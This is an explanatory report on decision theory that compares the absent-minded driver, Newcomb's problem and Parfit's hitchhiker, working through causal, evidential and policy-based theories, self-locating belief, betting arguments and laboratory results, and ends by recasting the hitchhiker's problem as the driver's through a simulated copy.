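# The Absent-Minded Driver, Newcomb's Problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker: Self-Location, Prediction and Randomised Choice

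## What are the three problems, and which theories are applied to them?

The absent-minded driver, Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The driver has to leave a highway at the right exit but cannot tell the exits apart. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put money in a box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The hitchhiker gets a lift out of the desert only if a motorist predicts that he will pay for it afterwards.

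The three problems come from separate literatures (game theory, the philosophy of rational choice, and ethics), but in each the agent's payoff depends on its general way of choosing as well as on the single act in front of it. The driver's way of choosing can come into play twice on one trip. In Newcomb's Problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker, the forecast also depends on how the agent chooses. If the predictor makes that forecast by running a copy of the agent, there are again two occasions of choice that look the same from the inside. The rest of this report examines how far that likeness goes, starting with exact statements of the problems.

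### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) described a man who sits in a bar and plans his drive home. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. At an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, because he does not remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this when he makes his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out external memory aids, such as a note on the dashboard.

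Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree. Each place in the tree where the agent acts is a decision point, and decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set. The agent knows which information set it has reached, but not which point within it, so a plan must give the same instruction for every point in the set. The driver therefore cannot carry out the plan "continue at the first intersection, exit at the second", even though it would take him home.

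Information sets with several points are common. For example, a card player who cannot see the opponent's hand is in one. In most games, a single round of play passes through at most one point in any set, but the driver can pass through both points in his on the same night. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness. It is a special case of imperfect recall, which means that an agent loses information it had earlier.

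The story doesn't depend on bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver could picture every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that he has reached the seventeenth. They also mention a 1957 reading by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act at different moments and follow common instructions. On the highway, these agents would be two employees, one at each intersection, with the same rulebook and no knowledge of which intersection is theirs. This reading is useful because a copy of an agent inside a predictor is more like a second employee than a forgetful driver.

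### Drawing a plan once and drawing afresh

Suppose first that the driver can only choose "exit" or "continue". Exiting earns 0, since he will leave at the first intersection he meets. Continuing takes him to the motel and earns 1, so he should plan to continue.

The driver can improve on this by randomising, but only if he does it at the right time. He might toss a coin in the bar to pick one of the two plans, and then stick to that plan. This is a mixed strategy in the strict sense, meaning one random draw among complete plans before the problem starts. If the draw selects "continue" with probability m, his expected payoff is m × 1 + (1 − m) × 0 = m, which is never more than 1. In every decision problem, with or without memory trouble, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the plans' expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed that of the best plan.

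Alternatively he can put the coin in his pocket and toss it at each intersection he comes to. This is a behavioural strategy, a fresh and independent draw at every decision point. It asks nothing of his memory, because the instruction is the same each time. Let p be the probability that he continues. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He continues once and then exits with probability p(1 − p), which gets him home for 4. With probability p² he continues twice and gets 1. His expected payoff is

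U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin (p = 1/2) earns 1.25, already better than the motel. The slope of U is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where U = 4/3. So his best plan is to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection. Over nine such trips he would on average end up three times in the disastrous area, twice at home and four times at the motel.

The best plan, or ex ante optimal policy, is the policy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem starts. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action at an information set, so the driver's policy is just the number p.

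The gain from randomising depends on absent-mindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that in a problem without it some plan with no random element does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. If a run of the problem visits each information set at most once, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities chosen at each set, and a straight line has its highest value at an end, where the agent acts one way for certain. If one run can visit the same set twice, the probability gets multiplied by itself, as p is in U(p), and the resulting curve can peak in the middle. They also prove a converse, that for any problem with absent-mindedness one can choose payoffs that make some behavioural strategy strictly better than every fixed plan. One puts the prize, like the driver's home, at the end of a path that requires different actions at points the agent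 cannot distinguish.

The driver's choice of plan in the bar is largely uncontroversial, since the plan fixes what he does at both intersections. The disagreement is about his choice on the road, where Piccione and Rubinstein found that he may want to abandon the best plan even though his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing unexpected.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick, a philosopher at Harvard, first published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who had devised it. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The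 agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Nozick set out two arguments in a reply to readers, printed in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The first compares the expected earnings from each choice. The predictor will almost certainly have foreseen what the agent does, so an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with 1,000, while an agent who takes one will almost certainly leave with a million. The second argument is from dominance, which means that one choice is better than the other in every possible state of the world. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more.

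In the same reply Nozick counted 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Of these, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, philosophers favoured two boxes over one by 39% to 31%, and the 48 decision theorists who answered did so by 73% to 21%. Most decision theorists therefore favour the choice they know leaves people poorer, for reasons that causal decision theory makes precise.

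Nozick's version also has a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will leave the choice to a random event. This rule makes randomising pointless. Without it, a policy in Newcomb's problem is a number q, the probability of taking only the opaque box, and the problem's description must include how the predictor responds to values of q between 0 and 1.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

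The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) told the original story in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers a great reward for a lift home. He has no money on him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He is "transparent", so a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also what Parfit calls never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert.

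Parfit argues that the man cannot decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would get him home. The man knows that he will have no reason to pay later and that he never acts without such a reason, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. Parfit is discussing the theory that the rational aim is one's own good, and he does not think the story refutes it. On this theory, a self-interested man who could make himself trustworthy would have every reason to do so, but paying would still be irrational when the time came.

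The version now in common use has higher stakes and fixed amounts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a dying traveller who values his life at the equivalent of 1,000,000 dollars. The price of rescue is 1,000 dollars, which he would withdraw from a cash machine in town. The rescuer cannot enforce payment but is extremely good at detecting lies. If death in the desert counts as 0, a traveller who reaches town and pays ends with 999,000, and one who reaches town and keeps the money ends with 1,000,000. But if the rescuer never errs, she picks up only those who would pay, so nobody gets the full 1,000,000. Let p now stand for the probability that the traveller pays once in town. A policy of p = 1 earns 999,000 and p = 0 earns nothing, so paying for certain is the better of those two.

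Parfit's Hitchhiker has almost the same structure as Newcomb's problem, except that the traveller already knows the prediction when he decides whether to pay, because the driver has taken him to town. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as equivalent to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million dollars before deciding whether to take the extra thousand as well.

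### Causal, evidential and policy-based theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Let x be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever x is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

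Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers use probabilities conditional on the act. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, someone who learned that they had one-boxed should expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and someone who learned that they had two-boxed should expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. So a follower of EDT takes one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished EDT from causal decision theory in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker.

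Nozick's 1974 reply supports two-boxing, the choice that earns less, with a case in which an act is evidence of a bad outcome but does not cause it. A person does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The person would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and he seems right, since the choice of career does not affect who his father is. Defenders of CDT likewise argue that taking only one box does not affect what is in the opaque box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia article explains, they can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, while holding that the act of one-boxing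 is irrational, which is also Parfit's position on keeping the promise.

In policy-based theories, the agent chooses a policy or the output of its decision procedure instead of a single act. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced under that name, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and it treats the predictor's model of that procedure as varying with the output. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent picks the whole policy that looks best from its beliefs before it made any observations. Followers of either theory take one box in Newcomb's problem, as followers of EDT do, but the other cases distinguish them from followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Nozick's gene case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Their agent smokes because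 a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of what the agent will decide, whereas the standard follower of EDT abstains.

The theories also disagree about Parfit's Hitchhiker. Once in town, a follower of CDT would keep the money, because paying would gain him nothing further. A follower of EDT would keep it too, because he would already know that he had been rescued, and paying would only be evidence that he had lost a thousand dollars. The driver predicts this and leaves both to die in the desert. A follower of a policy-based theory would pay, so the driver rescues him. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with the theory. It requires the agent to reason about what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning.

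The phrase "best plan" also needs a careful definition in problems with predictors. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. An adult follower of CDT would plan to take both boxes, even years ahead, because no plan made after birth can cause a different prediction. Cooper and colleagues therefore judge a policy by everything that varies with it, whether or not the agent causes it. This report uses "best plan" in that sense from here on. The best plan in Newcomb's problem is then to take one box, and the best plan for a hitchhiker facing a rescuer who always predicts correctly is to pay.

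### Sleeping Beauty, thirding and halfing

An agent who may be at any of several decision points needs beliefs about which one it is at, called self-locating beliefs. These matter for the absent-minded driver and also for an agent facing a predictor that works by simulation, since that agent might suspect that it is the simulation. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty, which Elga (2000) presented in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* and which had appeared under another description in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Elga answers 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of all wakings would follow heads. In general, this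 approach, called thirding or the self-indication assumption, gives each decision point credence in proportion to the expected number of visits to it. Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake and so has learned nothing about the coin. Halfing keeps the prior probability of each possible course of events and divides it among the decision points within that course, so heads gets 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4.

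## What should the absent-minded driver do at an intersection?

In the bar, the driver planned to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which earns him 4/3 on average. Writers on the problem have derived 4/9, 0.53 and 2/3 as the right probability of continuing once he reaches an intersection, though it seems that he should keep to his plan, since he knew he would reach one. They differ over how confident he should be that this is the first intersection, and over what his choice here implies about the other one.

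### Why the driver may want to change his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein first consider a driver who cannot randomise and has therefore planned to continue. This plan takes him past both intersections, so when he reaches one he thinks it equally likely to be either. Exiting would earn him 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, while continuing takes him to the motel for 1, so he would rather exit. But if he exits whenever he reaches an intersection, he cannot have passed one already. He must then be at the first, where exiting leads to the disastrous area, so he should continue after all, which brings him back to the plan he started with.

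A driver who can randomise has a similar problem. Let α be his credence that he is at the first intersection, and suppose he picks a new probability p of continuing and uses it for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first intersection, he can expect 4p − 3p², as in the bar. If he is at the second, he can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

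The slope of this is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), which is zero at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). That equals 2/3 only if α = 1, so the driver will want to keep to his plan only if he is sure he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable. Over nine trips under the plan, he reaches the first intersection nine times and the second six times, so thirding gives α = 9/15 = 3/5. The best p is then 1/3, which he values at 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the plan.

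If he had been continuing with probability 1/3 all along, though, he would reach the second intersection less often, and α would be 3/4 instead of 3/5. The best p would then be 1/2. In general, if q is the policy he has been following, thirding gives α = 1/(1 + q). As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* works out, the best new policy is then

p = (4 − 3q)/6.

Repeated revisions take him from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, and so on towards 4/9, the only value for which p = q. A driver who continues with probability 4/9 sees no reason to change, but he earns only 32/27, about 1.19, per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if a driver following it sees no reason to change it. By this definition, the best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, is not time consistent.

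This calculation keeps α fixed by the old policy q while p varies, because the driver's new choice cannot change whether he has already passed an intersection. The calculation also assumes that the new choice governs the next intersection, if there is one. It is not obvious how it could, since a resolution made at the first intersection would have to last until the second, and a driver who remembered making it would know that he had passed an intersection.

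The driver could entrust his resolution to a machine. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, imagine that he runs a program at each intersection to choose his probability of continuing. He can then type Y to accept its output, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some stated probability whenever he reaches an intersection. Suppose the original program's output is 2/3 and the replacement would use 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, typing N looks better, with an expected payoff of 9/5 rather than 8/5. The only original output that no replacement would appear to improve on is 4/9.

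Typing N would still be a mistake. A driver inclined to type N would do so at the first intersection, follow the 1/3 policy for the whole trip, and earn 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip instead of 4/3. He is misled by assuming that he typed Y earlier. If he knew that he was disposed to type N, he would realise that the program only asks him at the first intersection, so α = 1, and he would prefer the original 2/3.

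Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who responded in the same 1997 journal issue, built something like this into his definition of consistency. His driver assumes that he reconsiders only at the first intersection, so α equals 1 and the original plan remains optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this assumption makes sense only for a driver who finds that he wants to change his plan. A driver who reconsiders and keeps the plan has no reason to conclude that he is at the first intersection.

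### Treating the other intersection as fixed

In the same issue, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver at one intersection decides only what happens there, but he knows that whatever reasoning persuades him there would also persuade him at the other. Let b be the probability of continuing that he chooses now, and c the probability of continuing that he expects to use at the other intersection.

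If he is at the first intersection, he continues with probability b and then faces the second with probability c of continuing, which gives 4b(1 − c) + bc = 4b − 3bc. If he is at the second, he gets 4 − 3b. Since he reaches the second intersection c times for every visit to the first, thirding gives these cases credences 1/(1 + c) and c/(1 + c). His expected payoff is

(4b − 6bc + 4c)/(1 + c).

For a given c, his expected payoff is linear in b, with slope (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). If he expects c to be below 2/3, he should continue for certain, but then he would do the same at the other intersection, so his expectation was wrong. If he expects c to be above 2/3, he should exit for certain, and his expectation was wrong for the same reason. At c = 2/3 the slope is zero and every choice of b is worth 8/5. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else sees no gain in departing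 from it at the present decision point, so continuing with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper. They called it the modified multiself approach, because it treats the driver at each intersection as a separate "self" who takes the other's behaviour as given. They proved that with thirding beliefs the best plan always passes this test, but they did not accept the approach as the only correct one. The disagreement was partly about who had the burden of proof. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the other intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is just as mysterious for a driver to believe that changing his mind now is a one-off event, and no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later.

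Both sides have a point, because the driver's choice at one intersection is evidence about his choice at the other but does not influence it. On the trip as described, his choice at the first intersection affects whether he reaches the second, but not what he chooses there. Likewise, if the driver is two employees with the same rulebook, neither can change what the other does. For a follower of CDT, this favours Aumann and colleagues. A follower of EDT would care about the point Piccione and Rubinstein raise in reply, since a driver who finds himself choosing b has very good evidence that he chooses b at the other intersection too.

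Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) went further than Aumann and colleagues and blamed the paradox on a way of modelling that breaks basic rules of decision theory. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who have the same interests and are equally likely to act first. If both must use the same policy, the only equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. But the two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. This earns 2 on average, because half the time the continuing agent acts first and they get home. The driver cannot achieve that, because he cannot tell which agent he is. The game therefore reproduces the original problem only if both agents are required to act alike.

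### Does an indifferent driver have a reason to choose 2/3?

Under the calculation that supports 2/3, all the driver's options, including exiting for certain and continuing for certain, are worth 8/5 once he expects to use 2/3 at the other intersection. This is awkward, as the philosopher Schwarz argued in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), a draft paper. The driver knows that he would be equally indifferent at the other intersection, so it is hard to see why he should be certain that he would choose 2/3 there. If he expected even a slightly different probability there, he would prefer either to exit for certain or to continue for certain.

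A common answer is that the same indifference arises in many well-understood problems. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent picks each move with probability 1/3 is indifferent among them, yet game theorists still recommend choosing each with probability 1/3. Arbital compares the driver to the man in Death in Damascus, a story in which Death predicts which city a man will be in and waits for him there. Whichever city the man settles on, the other looks safer. One proposal is that followers of CDT should look for a policy that makes all their options look equally good when they assume they are following it. This gives 2/3 for the driver. But the proposal doesn't explain why an indifferent driver should act on that policy, so it mostly restates the recommendation.

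The plan made in the bar provides a better reason. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, defends a version of the view that a driver who reconsiders should take his other choices as given. He argues that a plan both gives instructions and coordinates what the decision maker expects at different points. The driver expects to use 2/3 at the other intersection because that is what he decided to do. Given that expectation, he has no reason to depart from the plan, and he doesn't need a new reason to follow it.

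This answers the objection for a driver who made a plan, but not for one who finds himself on the highway without one. He could work out what he would have planned and do that. A follower of a policy-based theory would reason this way, maximising 4p − 3p² at the intersection as he would have in the bar, without needing a credence about where he is. But a follower of CDT can't do the same without explaining why a plan he never made should determine what he expects himself to do.

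In a later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) argues that a driver who has not settled on any one coin can also be in a stable state, as long as the expected bias of the coin he will use is 2/3. So the causal calculation constrains what the driver expects himself to do but doesn't determine which coin he uses. This affects his earnings, because a driver torn between always exiting and always continuing would never get home if he resolved the matter the same way at both intersections.

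A driver who cannot randomise is even worse off. If he expects to continue at the other intersection, he should exit, and if he expects to exit there, he should continue, so neither policy is ratifiable. The best plan is still to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this case, and they point out that people do not always have a randomising device.

Schwarz's draft also includes a mistaken objection, that no policy is ratifiable if a second motel, worth 1, is added at the first exit. The slope is then (3 − 6c)/(1 + c), which is zero at c = 1/2, so that policy is ratifiable. The payoff of a plan becomes 1 + 3p − 3p², which also peaks at p = 1/2.

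### Treating the choice as evidence about both intersections

A follower of EDT would not hold c fixed while varying b. Learning that he had chosen b here would tell him that he chooses b at the other intersection, whether that choice is in the past or the future. So c should equal b everywhere in the formula, including in his credence about where he is. With thirding, the expected payoff becomes

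(8b − 6b²)/(1 + b).

Schwarz credits this formula to the appendix of Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003). Its slope is zero when 3b² + 6b − 4 = 0, which gives b = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At this value of b, the driver expects about 1.67, but his average over many trips is about 1.28, less than the 1.33 he would earn by following the plan.

The mismatch comes from how the formula counts trips. Its numerator is twice the expected payoff of a plan, 2(4b − 3b²), and its denominator is the expected number of intersections he reaches per trip. Every trip that ends at home or at the motel passes two intersections, so its payoff counts twice, while a trip to the disastrous area passes only one and has a payoff of zero. The driver is therefore maximising the average payoff per intersection visited, although he receives only one payoff per trip. Lowering b slightly below 2/3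 reduces his expected payoff per trip, but it reduces the expected number of visits by a larger proportion, so the average per visit rises.

Schwarz also uses this formula to diagnose the original paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein let the new choice govern the later intersection, which Schwarz reads as implicitly evidential reasoning. But they overlook that the new choice is also evidence about whether the driver has reached the second intersection. Correcting this moves the answer from 4/9 to 0.53. If the driver can reprogram himself, however, a follower of CDT would be right to leave the credence unchanged, because typing N affects what he does at later intersections but not at earlier ones.

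Halfing removes the mismatch. Under policy b, a trip reaches both intersections with probability b. Halfing splits this probability equally between them, so the driver's credence in being at the first is 1 − b/2. Each kind of trip keeps its original probability, so when he reaches an intersection his expected payoff is still 4b − 3b², which is highest at b = 2/3.

With thirding, a driver who follows the plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein report an example by Adam Grove and Halpern, who call this the expectation paradox. In the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse the same offer as soon as he reached an intersection, even though he had been certain he would reach one.

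In a 2008 draft, Schwarz took the agreement between halfing and the plan as a reason to accept halfing. But the two agree only if c = b, and a driver who follows CDT and holds c fixed gets a different result. With halfing, his credence in being at the first intersection is 1 − c/2. At c = 2/3, exiting is worth (1/3) × 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 1 = 5/3, so he would abandon the plan and continue for certain.

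The draft uses a more complicated calculation. Halfing puts half the probability of a two-intersection trip at the second intersection, so a driver who learned that he was at the first would become more confident that his trip was a short one. His credence that a coin with bias b will send him onwards falls to b/(2 − b), which is 1/3 for a fair coin. With this adjustment, the payoff curves upwards as a function of b, so the best choice is always at one end and no coin is stable. He should continue for certain if c is below about 0.74 and exit for certain if it is above.

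That result requires a follower of CDT to ignore the coin's known bias when he considers the effects of tossing it, and he might reasonably refuse. If he uses the bias b for the toss, and halfing only for his location, his expected payoff is a straight line in b. The line is flat when c ≈ 0.74, so continuing with that probability becomes ratifiable. This earns 1.316 per trip, slightly less than the plan earns.

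| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3, where every choice is worth 8/5 | No stable coin, or about 0.74 if the driver uses the coin's known bias |
| EDT | About 0.53, worth 1.67 on the road and 1.28 per trip | 2/3, worth 4/3 both on the road and per trip |

Schwarz's published paper no longer presents halfing as the cure. The draft had suggested that even a follower of CDT should set c equal to b, because the driver is certain to choose alike at every intersection. The published version compares all four pairings of CDT or EDT with halfing or thirding and finds that each has a different solution, although CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing both lead to 2/3. Those two differ in how they value the alternatives. Under EDT with halfing, a driver who had only a fair coin would value it at 5/4. Under CDT with thirding, a driver who expected to use 2/3 elsewhere would value it at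 8/5, the same as any other coin. In his notes, Schwarz still defends a principle behind halfing, that beliefs should stay as they are unless one learns something relevant. His blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* describes an interpretation of the driver's problem that remains unstable even if the driver can randomise.

### Can bets settle the matter?

Defenders of 0.53 can argue that the driver does learn something on the road. Suppose that each trip lasts for two periods. If the driver takes the first exit, he spends the second period in the disastrous area and sees no intersection. So when he sees an intersection, he can rule out being in the second period of such a trip. If he started by giving the two periods of each trip equal probability, this halves the weight of disastrous trips relative to the others. Under the plan, his odds of a safe end (home or the motel)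 rise from 2 to 1 in the bar to 4 to 1 on the road, which are the odds that thirding gives.

An argument from sequences of bets supports this way of updating. Suppose the driver follows the plan but keeps his odds at 2 to 1, as halfers do. In the bar, a bookmaker offers him a bet that pays 18 if the trip ends safely and costs him 22 if it ends in disaster. At every intersection, the bookmaker offers another bet that costs him 10 if the trip ends safely and pays 21 if it doesn't. His credence in a safe end is 2/3, so both bets look favourable, with expected values of about 4.67 for the bar bet and 0.33 for the road bet. But he loses money however the trip ends. A safe trip passes two intersections, so he takes the road bet twice and ends up with 18 − 20 = −2. A disastrous trip leaves him with −22 + 21 = −1.

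No pair of bets like this can guarantee a loss for a driver whose odds of a safe trip are exactly twice as high on the road as in the bar. Let s be his probability in the bar that the trip ends safely. Let the bar bet pay w if the trip is safe and x if it isn't, and let the road bet pay y or z in the same cases each time he takes it. If he accepts both bets, then sw + (1 − s)x is positive, and with the doubled odds so is 2sy + (1 − s)z. Adding these gives s(w + 2y) + (1 − s)(x + z) > 0. His total is w + 2y if the trip is safe and x + z if it isn't, so at least one of these totals must be positive. With any other odds on the road, a bookmaker can find a pair of bets that guarantees a loss.

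This is a good argument for thirding, but getting from thirding to 0.53 takes another step, which conflicts with the argument. The driver in the example judges each road bet on its own, on the grounds that he has no control over what he accepts at the other intersection. To reach 0.53, he has to judge his probability of continuing as though it applied at both intersections. If he judged bets that way too, the verdicts would be reversed. The halfer would count the road bet as costing 20 after a safe trip, value it at (2/3)(−20) + (1/3)(21) ≈ −6.3, and refuse it.

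The thirder who reasons this way is the one who accepts bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose the road bet pays him 10 if the trip ends safely and costs him 71 if not, and the bar bet costs him 21 if the trip ends safely and pays him 70 if not. On the road his credence in a safe end is 4/5, and he counts the road bet as paying 20 after a safe trip. He values it at 16 − 14.2 = 1.8 and accepts. In the bar he values the other bet at −14 + 23.3 = 9.3 and accepts it too. He loses 1 whether or not the trip ends safely. The betting argument therefore fits a driver who combines thirding with CDT, for whom the ratifiable policy is 2/3.

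Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) separate betting from driving in a similar way. In their example, *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger has no say over the route, and the car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that the passenger cannot tell apart. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. A ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average, because its chance of winning is 1/4. But a passenger who buys one at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, because trips that reach the second intersection involve two tickets and are more likely to win. A passenger may therefore sensibly value a ticket differently on the road and at the start. This gives a driver no reason to change his plan, because his choices affect where the car goes and he receives his payoff only once per trip.

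### What do people do?

Experimenters have tested whether people change their plans, though it is difficult to make them absent-minded. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, divided participants' attention so that they would lose track of which decisions they had already faced, and found that many behaved as the paradox predicts. But when planning, participants chose a single action that the experimenters applied at both intersections, so they could not plan to randomise separately at each one.

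In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) had 144 students in Jena play the absent-minded driver using an imaginary urn of 100 balls. The students chose how many balls were labelled "continue" and how many "exit", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. They first planned for 56 road maps with different payoffs and background colours. Then they went through a long series in which each map appeared twice, at unpredictable intervals, and chose again each time. Unlike in the original story, students still made the second choice if the first draw was "exit", but it didn't affect their payoff.

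In all ten sets of payoffs where the second exit was the best outcome, the students gave "continue" a lower probability when acting than when planning. On the maps with the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, two groups of 36 planned to continue 78% and 77% of the time, but chose 44% and 53% when acting.

The 44% is very close to 4/9, which is also the time-consistent answer in this modified game, but the students were probably not reasoning as Piccione and Rubinstein describe. The experimenters had asked this group to guess which intersection they were at. On these maps, students who guessed the first chose to continue 84% of the time on average, and those who guessed the second chose to continue 32% of the time. Some of this difference could reflect real memory. But in another version of the experiment, the computer decided at random which of the two choices applied to which intersection,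 so a guess was no better than a coin toss. Students still continued less often when they guessed that they were at the second intersection. At least some of them seem to have acted as if their guess were certain.

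## How does Parfit's Hitchhiker become the absent-minded driver?

In the usual version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, the motorist looks at the hitchhiker to predict what they will do. On the *Parfit's Hitchhiker* wiki page of the discussion forum LessWrong, the motorist is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading brief facial expressions. Nobody in that version faces the same choice twice, so turning it into the absent-minded driver's problem requires changing how the motorist makes the prediction.

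Suppose the motorist, called "the rescuer" from here on to distinguish her from the absent-minded driver, has a working copy of the hitchhiker. Before deciding whether to stop, she runs the copy once and gives it every impression that it has arrived in town and is standing at the cash machine. If the copy pays, she drives the real hitchhiker to town, where he chooses whether to pay. If the copy refuses, she leaves him in the desert.

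### Matching the two trees

The copy's choice corresponds to the first intersection and the real choice in town to the second. Being rescued without paying is worth a to the hitchhiker, being rescued and paying is worth b, and dying in the desert is worth 0, so the fare is a − b.

| Absent-minded driver | Parfit's Hitchhiker with one simulated run |
|---|---|
| First intersection | The copy's choice in the simulated town |
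| Second intersection | The hitchhiker's choice in the real town |
| Continue | Pay |
| Exit | Refuse |
| Exits at the first intersection: 0 | The copy refuses, and he dies in the desert: 0 |
| Continues, then exits: 4 | The copy pays and he refuses, so he rides free: a |
| Continues twice: 1 | Both pay: b |

With a = 4 and b = 1, this is exactly the driver's problem. The two choices belong to one information set because the copy sees exactly what the hitchhiker sees. The hitchhiker hasn't forgotten anything, since he never had the copy's memories, but the tree is the same as if he had. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of simulation as one source of imperfect recall. Someone simulates an agent to check that it is trustworthy, and the agent later acts for real without knowing what happened in the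 simulation.

The free ride is possible only if the copy and the hitchhiker can act differently while following the same policy, so each must make his own random draw. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) represents the driver's problem with one node for his decision rule and an arrow from it to each of his two decisions. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the rule. If the hitchhiker instead tossed his coin in the desert, before the rescuer copied him, he and the copy would both act on the same result, and he would never ride free.

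The copy must also care about what happens to the real hitchhiker. If it cared only about keeping its own simulated thousand dollars, it would refuse to pay, even if that meant the real hitchhiker was left in the desert.

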